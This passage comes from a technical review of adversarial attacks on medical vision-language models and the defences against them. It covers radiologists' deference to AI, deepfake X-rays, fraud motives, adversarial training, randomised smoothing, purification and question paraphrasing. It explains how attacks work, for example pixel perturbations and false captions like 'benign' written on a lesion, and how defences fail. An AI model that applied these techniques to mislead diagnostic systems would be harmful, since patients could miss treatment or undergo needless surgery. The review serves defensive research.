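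If we take 70% as a rough value of $r$ for the altered CT scan, the patient has a 62% chance of leaving with an undetected tumour, compared with 15% without the attack. Review lowers both risks, but the risk with the attack is still about four times as high. The true value of $r$ could be lower for an attack. Software tends to make ordinary mistakes on images that are also hard for people, but an attacker can make it miss an obvious tumour, which a radiologist who looked at the scan would be more likely to see.

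People do not always defer to machines. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) examined how second readers check the first reading. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from AI rather than a person. The second readers seem to have been more sceptical of the AI, and they dismissed a few cancers that it correctly flagged. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as first reader, at 80.8% against 85.0% with a human first reader, because the AI raised more false alarms.

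Training users in AI does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o, which gave one of the two groups suggestions with planted errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted it, and the group given the errors did significantly worse.

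A warning at the right moment seems to help somewhat. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians trained in AI evaluated six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the chatbot's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. This rating could fail on an altered image, because a single attack may mislead all three models. One false word in the corner of a skin photograph reduced the accuracy of three companies' models to almost zero.

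### Whether explanations help reviewers

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments on explanations, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist assessed 20 cases with CT or MRI images. One group had no AI. The other three saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

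Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their data on wrong diagnoses do not support this very well. Radiologists who saw flawed reasoning adopted the wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases, almost the same as the 25.0% to 30.6% for those who saw a plain diagnosis. Those who saw a ranked list did much worse, adopting a wrong first item 63.3% to 80.0% of the time. Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may be that GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned, in 80% of cases compared with 75%. Among cases where its answers and explanations were equally good or equally bad in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. That analysis left out many cases where AI support could have made a difference, so it does not settle the question.

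GPT-4 made ordinary mistakes in this experiment, and nobody had designed its reasoning to deceive. Under attack, a model's explanation may be wrong in a way that supports the false answer. This happened when a false label changed models' observations about bleeding as well as their answers. A reviewer who read only the text would find the explanation and the answer consistent.

A heatmap might do better because it prompts the reviewer to look at the image again. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), participants diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, using either the AI's prediction alone or the prediction with the important regions highlighted. When the prediction was wrong, their confidence fell by an average of 0.154 with highlighting and 0.056 without it. When it was right, their confidence rose by 0.409 with highlighting and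 0.296 without it. Confidence moved further in the right direction with highlighting in both cases, but the standard errors were large, and wrong predictions still misled some participants.

A strange heatmap is weak evidence of an attack, because heatmaps can often look wrong to reviewers in normal use. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), radiographers disagreed with the AI's heatmaps 45.8% of the time and fully agreed only 22.2% of the time. Even a heatmap that looks right may not show what the model used.

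### Whether radiologists can spot a manipulated image

Reviewers could also catch an attack by noticing that someone has tampered with the image. Two studies from 2026 tested radiologists on X-rays generated entirely by AI. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes the one by Tordjman and colleagues, which recruited 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries and used 264 X-rays, half real and half generated. When the radiologists did not know the study's purpose and were asked only whether they had noticed anything unusual, 41% identified AI-generated images. Once they knew that some X-rays were fake, they told real from fake with 75% accuracy. Years of experience made no difference, unlike in the studies of wrong advice.

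*Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how well four radiologists could tell 320 real chest X-rays from 1,280 synthetic ones made with newer image generators, gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview. They recognised 56.1% of the fakes generated from a written description but only 34.0% of those based on a real X-ray of a healthy person, and they called 7.6% of the real X-rays fake. In a hospital where one X-ray in 1,000 was a fake based on a real X-ray, readers with these rates would wrongly flag about 76 real X-rays per 1,000 images and miss the fake about two times out of three. Fakes were easier to spot beside the original X-ray, but clinicians rarely have the original.

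These results do not directly apply to adversarial examples, which add faint noise to the real scan. The closest evidence for adversarial examples, such as the interns' ratings of MedFocusLeak, is weaker.

Faint noise leaves the tumour visible, so a radiologist can find it without suspecting an attack. But if someone has replaced the X-ray with a convincing fake, even a careful reading gives the wrong diagnosis. An attacker who can change the file therefore has less need for an attack that fools only the model, because a fake image might fool both the model and the radiologist.

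### Motives

In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) argued that health care could be among the first places where people use adversarial examples in practice, mainly because of money. US insurers already use machine learning to screen claims, and medical fraud is by their account a $250 billion industry. They imagine an insurer that pays to remove a mole only if a model classifies a photograph of it as melanoma. A fraudster might begin by submitting a photograph of another patient's mole. If the insurer checked whose mole it was, the fraudster could then alter the right patient's photograph until the model classified it as melanoma.

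Drug companies could have a similar incentive if regulators let algorithms measure trial results, since adding noise to the images taken after treatment could make a drug look effective. Some attackers might mean well, such as a doctor who words a patient's record so that an insurer's model approves a painkiller the patient badly needs.

In all these examples, the attacker is the person who normally supplies the data, so they don't need to break into a hospital, and often no clinician reviews the model's answer. Finlayson told Axios in *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019) that the concern is not a doctor manipulating cancer diagnoses to harm patients, because "There's way more effective ways to kill a person". The immediate victim of fraud may be an insurer, but a patient could also undergo needless surgery.

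Later studies add attackers who want to cause harm or threaten it. Clusmann and colleagues list blackmailers, malicious insiders and political actors, and point out that a malicious browser extension alone could alter what a clinician sends to a model. In their surgical study, Zhang and colleagues mention ransomware criminals and states that want to disrupt medical services. According to RSNA, Tordjman adds that fractures could be fabricated as evidence in lawsuits. An extortionist might not need a high success rate, because a credible claim to have altered some unidentified scans could force a hospital to recheck thousands.

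### Whether such attacks are realistic

People who want to cheat may have simpler options than adversarial examples. "There are a lot of easier ways to defraud the system, frankly," Matthew Lungren, then at Stanford, told Axios, though he also wanted developers to protect medical AI against such attacks before using it on patients. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues had argued that papers on defences mostly studied toy games unrelated to any specific security concern. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which draws on evaluations of deployed systems, also found that attackers have methods besides adversarial examples.

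Apruzzese and colleagues object that "real attackers don't compute gradients," a phrase quoted in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). They worked with industry and could not identify an attacker who did. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that detects network intrusions, where outsiders can't see the model's gradients or easily query it, and where the data's features constrain one another.

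Those obstacles are smaller for images. An attacker can change pixels almost freely and use public image encoders as stand-ins for a private model. Gradients aren't necessary either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could try random changes and keep whichever worked best. Visual prompt injection, such as writing "benign" on a photograph, is simpler still. The sceptics expect real attackers to prefer simple tricks like this, so their argument counts far more against elaborate pixel attacks than against misleading text.

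Finlayson and colleagues also expect fraudsters to try simple methods first. So the two sides disagree about fraud mainly over whether people will turn to adversarial examples once insurers and hospitals block the easier methods. Finlayson and colleagues themselves saw a risk in acting too early, because regulators might commit to rules based on the wrong idea of how attackers behave.

The sceptics also argue that ordinary errors do more harm, and the available figures support this. In the GPT-4o example, attackers would have to alter about a third of all tumour scans to cause as many misses as the model's own mistakes. People also make many errors without AI. Spitzer and colleagues cite an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable over half a million people a year in the United States. In busy Chinese hospitals, as many as 15% to 20% of radiology reports contain errors,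 and 3% to 5% of those errors carry a real risk of delay or harm, according to *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*. This amounts to roughly 5 to 10 dangerous reports in every 1,000. A hospital with a fixed budget might save more patients by reducing those errors than by defending against attackers. The comparison could change if one attack reached many hospitals at once, and it doesn't account for how serious the risk is to a person whom an attacker has singled out.

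None of these studies documents a real attack on a medical vision-language model that harmed a patient. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care, and the later medical studies describe possible attackers but no actual attacks. The misled car in Florida and the punching robot dog in Taiwan were demonstrations.

The lack of known cases is some evidence that such attacks are rare, but a successful one would be hard to recognise. A hospital that discovers a missed tumour a year later could attribute it to ordinary error, since both models and radiologists miss tumours. To find out whether someone had tampered with the scan, the hospital would need the exact file the model received and an untouched original to compare it with.

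## Defences and how much they protect

A hospital may never find out that someone altered a scan, so it has good reason to want a model that is hard to fool. Developers can retrain a model on altered inputs, or leave it unchanged and process each image or question before the model answers. Either defence can look strong against a weak attack, so the most informative tests use adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

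### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers generate attacks during training and teach the model to answer correctly anyway. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,q,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, q,\, y)\Bigr].$$

In adversarial training, the inner maximisation is the attack, usually a few steps of projected gradient descent. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images that the attack produces. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on a clean photograph and 0.2 on the altered copy, the cross-entropy losses are about 0.11 and 1.61. Ordinary training can reduce the loss on the clean photograph only slightly, while adversarial training tries to reduce the much larger loss on the altered copy.

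Running an attack at every training step is expensive. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, write that it often adds five to ten times more computation, and training CLIP is costly to begin with. Early defences therefore started from a finished CLIP model and retrained only the image encoder. TeCoA, the first of them, trains the encoder to match altered images with short texts that name their classes. FARE uses no text. It pulls the vector of each altered image towards the vector that the original encoder $f_{\text{orig}}$ gives the clean image:

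$$\min_\theta \sum_x \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \bigl\|f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_{\text{orig}}(x)\bigr\|_2^2.$$

A developer can put a FARE encoder into an existing model such as LLaVA without retraining the language model, because the vectors it produces stay close to those of the original encoder.

Several successors use better text. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) and *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) replace the class names with richer descriptions. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps FARE's objective and adds a term that holds each altered image closer to its own caption than to the most similar wrong one. The gain over FARE was modest. Under attacks with a budget of 2/255, LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 30.1% accuracy on four visual question-answering datasets with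 the new encoder, compared with 29.0% with FARE and 2.5% with the original CLIP encoder.

*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) instead retrains CLIP's text encoder to resist changes to words. This helps systems that use CLIP to match texts with images. LLaVA uses only CLIP's image encoder, so it would gain no protection against a reworded question.

Wang, Xie and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model, ΔCLIP, on altered images from the start, using about 5.8 billion training samples. They then built it into LLaVA, and in one version continued the adversarial training while LLaVA learned to follow instructions. The table shows accuracy in percent under white-box attack. TextVQA consists of questions about writing in photographs.

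| Image encoder in LLaVA | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 71.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 37.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 61.8 | 31.3 | 22.4 | 19.5 | 5.1 |
| FARE | 66.4 | 30.5 | 20.7 | 26.2 | 4.2 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 17.7 |
| ΔCLIP, continued training | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 | 38.2 | 22.5 |

ΔCLIP is larger than the other encoders and takes higher-resolution images, which may explain part of its lead. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, compared encoders of the same size. Under their strongest attack, at 8/255, average accuracy on four sets of questions was 14.2% with FARE and 25.9% with an encoder that had adversarial pretraining. Continued adversarial training raised the second figure to 30.2%. So adversarial pretraining seems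 to help by itself, though less than the table suggests.

Even 52.4% is a low score for a model that informs risk-sensitive decisions. Tan and Bansal's language-only baseline scored 44.3% on a similar test without images. Under attack, the LLaVA versions with TeCoA and FARE scored lower than that baseline, so a user would have been better off without the image.

The protection a defence appears to give also depends heavily on the strength of the attack used to test it. Malik and colleagues first ran a single attack at 8/255, which left LLaVA with 12.5% accuracy using the original CLIP and 25.9% using FARE. Their stronger attack tried several correct answers as the label, then attacked the surviving images again at higher numerical precision. It reduced accuracy to zero with the original CLIP and 14.2% with FARE.

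Both studies found that adversarial training fails when it starts from an ordinary encoder. In Malik and colleagues' test, it cut LLaVA's average accuracy on unaltered images from 54.5% to 36.5% and left accuracy under the strongest attack at zero. Developers therefore probably cannot make a finished model robust just by adding altered images to the last stage of training.

### The cost in clean accuracy

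Retraining the encoder reduces accuracy most where small details matter. In the table above, TeCoA lowered clean accuracy by 10 percentage points on VQAv2 and by 18 on questions about writing in images, while FARE lowered it by 5 and 11. ΔCLIP avoided this loss but took about a week to train on a pod of Google's specialised AI chips.

Clean accuracy can fall much further on unusual images. On the EuroSAT satellite images, Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured clean accuracy of 63.1% for the original CLIP model, 16.3% for their robust version and 10.1% for FARE. EuroSAT has ten classes, so guessing would score about 10%. ΔCLIP scored 37.8% on clean satellite images and 5.0% under attack at 4/255. Medical scans also look very different from web photographs. If a hospital installed a robust encoder without testing it on its own scans, more patients could die from ordinary errors than were saved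 by the protection against attacks.

Adversarial training also protects only against the kinds of change used in training. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output exact sentences by changing pixel values by up to 16/255. They succeeded in 65% of attempts with FARE and 3.3% with the most robust version of their own model. But some of the images they optimised against their own models contained faint pieces of the target sentence. When noise stops working, the optimisation seems to write the target text into the image instead, which is a hidden form of visual prompt injection. The researchers suggest adding attacks that use text in images to the training.

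### SafeMed-R1

*SafeMed-R1* applies adversarial training to multiple-choice questions about medical images. It starts from Qwen3-VL-4B and first trains the model to give correct answers to altered inputs. It then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each altered input, a second model gives the reasoning in answer $i$ a reward $r_i$, and training compares that reward with the others in the group:

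$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s_r$ its standard deviation. Rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 give values of about −0.8, −0.3 and 1.1, so training makes answers like the third more likely and answers like the other two less likely.

The table gives overall accuracy, in percent, on eight types of medical image.

| Version of Qwen3-VL-4B | Clean | Under attack |
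|---|---|---|
| No medical fine-tuning | 78.00 | 59.50 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, direct answers | 95.43 | 26.07 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, written reasoning | 94.25 | 25.14 |
| SafeMed-R1, direct answers | 92.77 | 82.27 |
| SafeMed-R1, written reasoning | 91.47 | 84.45 |

SafeMed-R1's headline gain of 59 percentage points is measured against the ordinary fine-tuned model. Against the model before any medical fine-tuning, the gain is 25 points. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have raised clean accuracy but made the model far more fragile, which should worry hospitals that adapt a general model to their own data. The comparison with the original model is rough, because its score for every image type is a whole number, which suggests it was tested on about 100 questions per type rather than the full test set of 17,662.

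These tests used only one attack, non-adaptive projected gradient descent on the image. The SafeMed-R1 paper acknowledges that it left out other optimisation methods, attacks on the text and attacks on the reasoning. Its results section gives no perturbation budget. The attack may have been weak, since it left an undefended model with 59.5% accuracy, whereas strong attacks reduced LLaVA's accuracy to zero.

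A weak attack would also explain why SafeMed-R1 succeeded with an ordinary starting model when adversarial training of LLaVA failed. Alternatively, multiple-choice questions on a narrow set of topics may be easier to defend. Telling these explanations apart would require testing SafeMed-R1 against a stronger attack.

The design also includes randomised smoothing, which is meant to guarantee that small changes to the input don't change the answer. The paper states the theorem but reports no certified results, on the grounds that they require too much computation for large models. The 84.45% is therefore evidence only for the training.

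### Training against misleading text

Pixel-level training does little to protect against false labels, which require their own training examples. In *Aloe-Vision*, Guasch-Martí, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) trained two medical models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, for one extra round on about 17,200 examples with misleading cues. Every example used an X-ray from a single collection of fractures. They then tested the models on HEART, a benchmark built from eight other medical datasets that include MRI and ultrasound.

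The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the extra training. In the classification task, the model has to name what the image shows, and guessing would score about 42%. In the detection task, it has to pick the correct region, and guessing would score 25%.

| Task and misleading cue | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, no cue | 59.6 → 65.3 | 63.0 → 66.6 |
| Classification, false caption in the image | 2.3 → 13.7 | 3.5 → 16.2 |
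| Classification, false caption in the prompt | 15.0 → 43.8 | 8.2 → 51.0 |
| Classification, wrong answer suggested | 41.6 → 50.2 | 75.0 → 63.5 |
| Detection, no cue | 69.1 → 76.9 | 72.5 → 82.0 |
| Detection, false caption in the image | 66.4 → 75.3 | 4.0 → 31.0 |
| Detection, false caption in the prompt | 10.3 → 58.5 | 2.9 → 57.0 |
| Detection, wrong region suggested | 26.3 → 68.6 | 19.7 → 54.3 |
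| Detection, wrong legend | 34.4 → 58.0 | 9.4 → 33.1 |

Training on fracture X-rays clearly improved robustness on other datasets and hardly changed accuracy on standard medical tests. The results don't fully support Guasch-Martí and colleagues' conclusion that the robustness transfers reliably to other specialties and image types, because they are averaged over all image types and HEART also contains X-rays. The gain on ultrasound alone could be much smaller.

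The extra training also used the same kinds of cue as the test, so the test shows that the protection carries over to new images, but not whether it carries over to new kinds of cue. An attacker could invent a cue that the developers had not thought of.

False captions inside the image, such as "benign" written on a melanoma, remained very effective after training. The models classified only 13.7% and 16.2% of these images correctly, far below chance, so they were still following the caption most of the time. The same attack reduced the accuracy of GPT-5.2, which had no such training, from 70.2% to 6.4%.

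The one score that fell is hard to interpret. Before the extra training, the 72B model did better with a wrong suggestion (75.0%) than with none (63.0%), perhaps because it treated a suggestion as an option to rule out. This also casts doubt on the gains, since a model could score well on HEART by distrusting every cue, even though most labels in a hospital are true. A fairer test would mix true and false captions and check whether the model still used the true ones.

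### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing offers certified robustness, which is a proof (often a statistical one) that no change to the image below a stated size alters the answer. The developer makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, asks the model the same question about every copy and returns the most common answer. When the noise is large compared with an attacker's change, the noisy copies of the original and altered images are similar, so the change can shift the vote only slightly.

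The theorem makes this exact. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the most common answer has a probability of at least $p$, where $p$ is above one half. Then no change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, such as 0 for 0.5 and 2.33 for 0.99. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1.

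With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is about 0.58. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each of them by 8/255 gives a length of

$$\sqrt{150{,}528}\times\frac{8}{255} \approx 12.2,$$

about 21 times the radius. The guarantee therefore does not cover an ordinary attack at 8/255. If the attacker spread the change evenly over the whole image, it would cover less than 0.4 of one brightness level per value. It would also cover changes of 8/255 within a square of about 10 by 10 pixels.

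More noise would not close the gap. Reaching a radius of 12.2 with the same $p$ would require a $\sigma$ of about 5.2, five times the full brightness range, which would leave nothing of the image. Added text also falls outside the certified radius, since turning 200 black pixels white, enough for a short word in small letters, is a change of length 24.

Certification takes many runs of the model, because the developer can only estimate $p$ by sampling. To establish that $p$ is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence, the model must give the same answer on all 688 noisy copies of an input. That is practical for an occasional biopsy decision but far too slow for a moving car. Free-text reports on the same scan rarely match word for word, so a developer would also have to extract a short finding from each one before counting votes.

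A certified answer can still be wrong, because the theorem guarantees only that small changes to the input do not alter it. If a smoothed model misses a faint nodule on the clean scan, it will also miss it on slightly altered copies. The smoothing itself may hide such a nodule when it adds noise with a standard deviation of a quarter of the brightness range.

PromptSmooth addresses part of this problem for medical models. According to *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026), PromptSmooth learns text prompts that keep a model accurate on noisy images, using a few examples or none. The hospital does not have to retrain the model. Better accuracy under noise raises $p$ and therefore the radius. With $\sigma = 0.25$, raising $p$ from 0.70 to 0.95 would increase the radius from 0.13 to 0.41. This makes certification more useful for very small changes, but 0.41 is still far short of 12.2. Xu and colleagues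 add that most smoothing methods of this kind suit particular architectures and classification tasks, so they do not carry over easily to models that write reports.

### Cleaning and checking the image

Many perturbations are fragile, and a defender can try to damage them before the model receives the image. JPEG compression, for example, removes fine detail, including some of the perturbation. In Xu and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5 with perturbations of 2/255, compression raised accuracy on VQAv2 from 45% to 68%, and random changes to the image raised it to 70%. But attackers can prepare for these defences. M-Attack-V2 and similar attacks were almost as successful against several commercial models after compression.

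Malik and colleagues added random noise to each image just before LLaVA received it. This raised accuracy under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on clean images. The noise still helped when the attacker knew about it and averaged the attack over many noisy copies, but it did not withstand fully white-box adaptive attackers. Malik and colleagues therefore call it a black-box defence, which is an unusual use of the term because their attacker has the model's weights and lacks only the details of the noise.

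In the same study, adding noise raised the cosine similarity between the vectors of the clean and altered images from 0.53 to 0.71. The noise worked because it moved the altered image's vector part of the way back towards the clean image's.

A detector could use the same effect by comparing an image's vectors with and without added noise and flagging images whose vectors move unusually far. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for a perturbation that stays stable under noise. The detector would also work only on ordinary models, since Malik and colleagues found that noise moved the vectors of clean and altered images by similar amounts in their adversarially trained model. If one image in 10,000 is altered, even a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of clean images will raise about 100 false alarms for every real attack.

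Diffusion purification goes further than added noise. It first mixes the image $x$ with random noise $\eta$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\eta,$$

where a smaller $\bar\alpha_t$ means more noise. A diffusion model, the kind of program that generates images by removing noise step by step, then reconstructs a clean picture. The noise drowns the perturbation, and the reconstruction should contain only what is plausible in an image of that kind.

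The value of $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much noise purification adds. Too little noise leaves the attack effective, but too much removes fine details that the diffusion model must then reconstruct, and it might smooth away a small tumour or invent one. The same could happen with a distant pedestrian a few pixels wide. A hospital would need to test purification on small lesions, because average image quality could be excellent even if a lesion had been erased.

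### Asking the question in several ways

PDA changes the question and leaves the image unaltered. A separate language model rewrites the question in five ways and splits each version into three simpler questions. The vision-language model answers all fifteen. The language model then combines the answers for each version, and the final answer is the one that the majority of the five versions give. The language model writes the questions without receiving the image, so altered pixels cannot affect them.

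On VQAv2, with LLaVA-1.5-7B and a budget of 2/255, PDA raised accuracy under attack from 44.5% to 75.4% and left clean accuracy about the same. FARE reached 70.3% in the same test. Xu and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks that averaged over many paraphrases, many decompositions or both, and accuracy with PDA stayed between 70% and 74%.

The attacks in the PDA tests were probably weak. With the same model, question set and budget, Wang, Zhang and colleagues reduced undefended LLaVA's accuracy to 7.7%. Quadrupling the budget to 8/255 in the PDA tests lowered undefended accuracy only to 39%, whereas other studies reduced it to zero. Testing with an adaptive version of a weak attack gives little evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

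The defence depends on the attack failing for some wordings of the question. A majority vote over five independent answers is right 84% of the time if each answer is right 70% of the time, but if each is right only 30% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 16%. Attention Hijacking produced the attacker's answer on 95.7% of unrelated questions to InternVL-2.5. Against such an image, most of the answers to fifteen questions would be wrong, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Xu and colleagues did not test PDA against attacks of this kind.

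When commercial models were sent attack images prepared on LLaVA, PDA raised accuracy on VQAv2 from 81% with no defence to 90% for GPT-5, and from 82% to 88% for a Claude model. Some of this gain may reflect better accuracy in general rather than protection from the attack, because PDA also raised LLaVA's accuracy on clean images from 62.5% to 75.8% in one of the other tests.

The full version took 15.5 seconds per image instead of 4.5, and the fastest variant took 5.5. The choice of helper also matters. With Llama-3.1-8B as the helper, the Ovis2 model's accuracy under attack was 61.2%, compared with 88.0% with no defence.

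### Keeping attention on the relevant region

Since several attacks draw attention away from the important feature, an obvious response is to train the model to keep it there. One way is to add a penalty to adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; L(\theta,x+\delta,q,y) + \lambda\, D\bigl(A(x+\delta),\,A(x)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

$A$ is the model's attention map, $D$ measures the distance between two maps, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. If an attack would move attention from a lesion to the background, training with this penalty teaches the model to keep it on the lesion. This helps only if the model attends to the right region in the clean image.

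In medicine, a simpler option is to outline the relevant region with a separate program and blank out the rest. That would remove the perturbation in MedFocusLeak, which changes only the background. But it would also remove any evidence outside the outline, such as a second tumour.

The penalty protects only the attention weights, so an attacker who knows about it can change the patch vectors instead. Suppose the lesion's patch has a weight of 0.67 and a value of +1 towards "tumour", while the other patches have a combined weight of 0.33 and a value of −0.5. The weighted total is about +0.5. If altered pixels change the lesion's value to −0.2, the total falls to about −0.3 and the answer flips, although the attention map is unchanged. The attacker can also add the defender's penalty to the attack to find perturbations that keep the map in place.

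This would probably work in many cases, since attacks on robot arms, and on InternVL-2.5 when the attacker knew the question, did about as well without a term that targets attention. A defence based only on attention should therefore help most against attacks that have to work for many different questions.

Such a defence would not stop a false label from misleading the model. A model that reads text has to attend to it, and a word printed beside a lesion may lie inside the region that the defence protects.

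### Whether step-by-step reasoning protects

The evidence on whether reasoning protects models is mixed, partly because few studies isolate its effect. Under attack, the version of SafeMed-R1 that reasons in writing scored 2.2 points higher than the version that answers directly. The SafeMed-R1 paper attributes the gain to reasoning, but the reasoning version also went through an extra stage of adversarial training. Among the ordinary fine-tuned models, the one that reasoned did slightly worse under attack.

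In the PDA tests, using a reasoning version of LLaVA raised accuracy under attack from 45% to 51% on VQAv2 and from 25% to 53% on ImageNet-D, which tests object recognition. Xu and colleagues describe the gains from reasoning as limited, which fits the VQAv2 result better than the ImageNet-D result. Taking a vote among several reasoning attempts added 4 points on VQAv2 and 7 on ImageNet-D.

Reasoning did not protect models against false captions in images. On HEART's classification task, two models that reason before answering, GLM-4.5V and MiMo-VL-7B, saw their scores fall from 70.2% and 54.6% respectively to 0.3%. In the surgical videos, step-by-step instructions helped one model and harmed another.

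Reasoning can help when the model's vectors still hold enough correct evidence to expose a contradiction. Developers should not count reasoning as a defence until a test isolates its effect, though it may improve accuracy.

| Defence | Attacks covered | Cost | Strongest test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained encoder (FARE) | Small pixel changes | 5 points of clean accuracy on VQAv2, more on fine text | Partial: 14.2% average accuracy under the strongest white-box attack at 8/255 |
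| Adversarial pretraining (ΔCLIP with continued training) | Small pixel changes | A week on a large pod of AI chips; heavy losses on satellite images | 52.4% on VQAv2 under white-box attack at 8/255 |
| SafeMed-R1 | Small pixel changes to medical images | About 3 points of clean accuracy | 84.45% under projected gradient descent; no adaptive attack |
| Aloe-Vision's extra training | False captions, suggestions and legends | About 17,200 extra examples | Large gains on other datasets, but 14–16% when classifying images with false captions |
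| Randomised smoothing, including PromptSmooth | Any change shorter than the certified radius | Hundreds of model runs per answer | A proof, but only up to about 0.58 in the worked example |
| Compression | Fragile pixel changes | Very little | 68% on VQAv2 under a weak attack at 2/255 |
| Added noise | Fragile pixel changes | Little clean accuracy on everyday photographs | An attack averaged over noisy copies; fails against full white-box adaptive attacks |
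| Diffusion purification | Pixel changes that the added noise can drown | An extra image model; may erase or invent small features | No result on risk-sensitive images in these studies |
| PDA | Pixel changes that depend on the wording | Up to 3.4 times the running time | 70–74% under adaptive but probably weak attacks at 2/255 |
| Attention penalty | Attacks that must move attention | Retraining; correct attention on clean images | No adaptive result in these studies |

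## Testing a model before relying on it

A published robustness score measures how a model performed on images and questions, and against an attacker, that someone else chose. A hospital or carmaker deciding whether to rely on the model needs to test it on the decisions it would be used for there.

Testers first name the decision the model will inform, such as whether a chest X-ray can wait until the next day, and the important features it depends on, such as a collapsed lung. They then write down what an attacker could do, including whether the attacker could alter the file or only add text, how many times they could try, and whether they could find out about the defences. Next, the testers measure accuracy on unaltered images, separately for each important feature, because an attack result means little without that baseline. Finally, they attack the model and sort its errors by their likely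 consequences.

Suppose two models each give 20 wrong answers on 400 attacked X-rays. The first model's errors are 18 false alarms for a collapsed lung and two missed cases. The second's are two false alarms and 18 missed cases. Both have an adversarial accuracy of 95%, but the second leaves 18 patients untreated instead of two.

### One set of answers, five success rates

A hypothetical test uses 200 chest X-rays, each with one lung nodule. The model is asked whether there is a nodule and, if so, in which lung. The attacker wants the exact reply "No nodule is seen." Before the attack, the model answers 160 correctly and misses the nodule in the other 40. After the attack, it denies the nodule in 64 of the 160 it had answered correctly, using the attacker's exact words in 16 of those 64, and places the nodule in the wrong lung in another 32. It still misses the original 40, but now uses the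 attacker's exact words for four of them.

| What counts as a success | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The exact target sentence, among all images | 20 of 200 | 10% |
| A nodule newly missed, among all images | 64 of 200 | 32% |
| A right answer turned wrong, among images first answered correctly | 96 of 160 | 60% |
| Any wrong answer, among all images | 136 of 200 | 68% |
| A judge model finds the report changed, among all images | 140 of 200 | 70% |

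(The last row assumes that the judge flags the 96 new errors and 44 harmless rewordings.)

The studies in earlier sections measured attack success differently. The main Attention Hijacking tests required the model to output the exact target sentence, Guan and colleagues counted only questions the model had answered correctly before the attack, and the M-Attack tests relied on a judge's score.

The number of tries matters as much as the definition. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a comparison between two attacks on a text model. One attack got a single response per request, while the other got 392 and needed only one to succeed. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ independent tries is

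$$1-(1-p)^K,$$

so an attack that works 1% of the time would score 98% with 392 tries.

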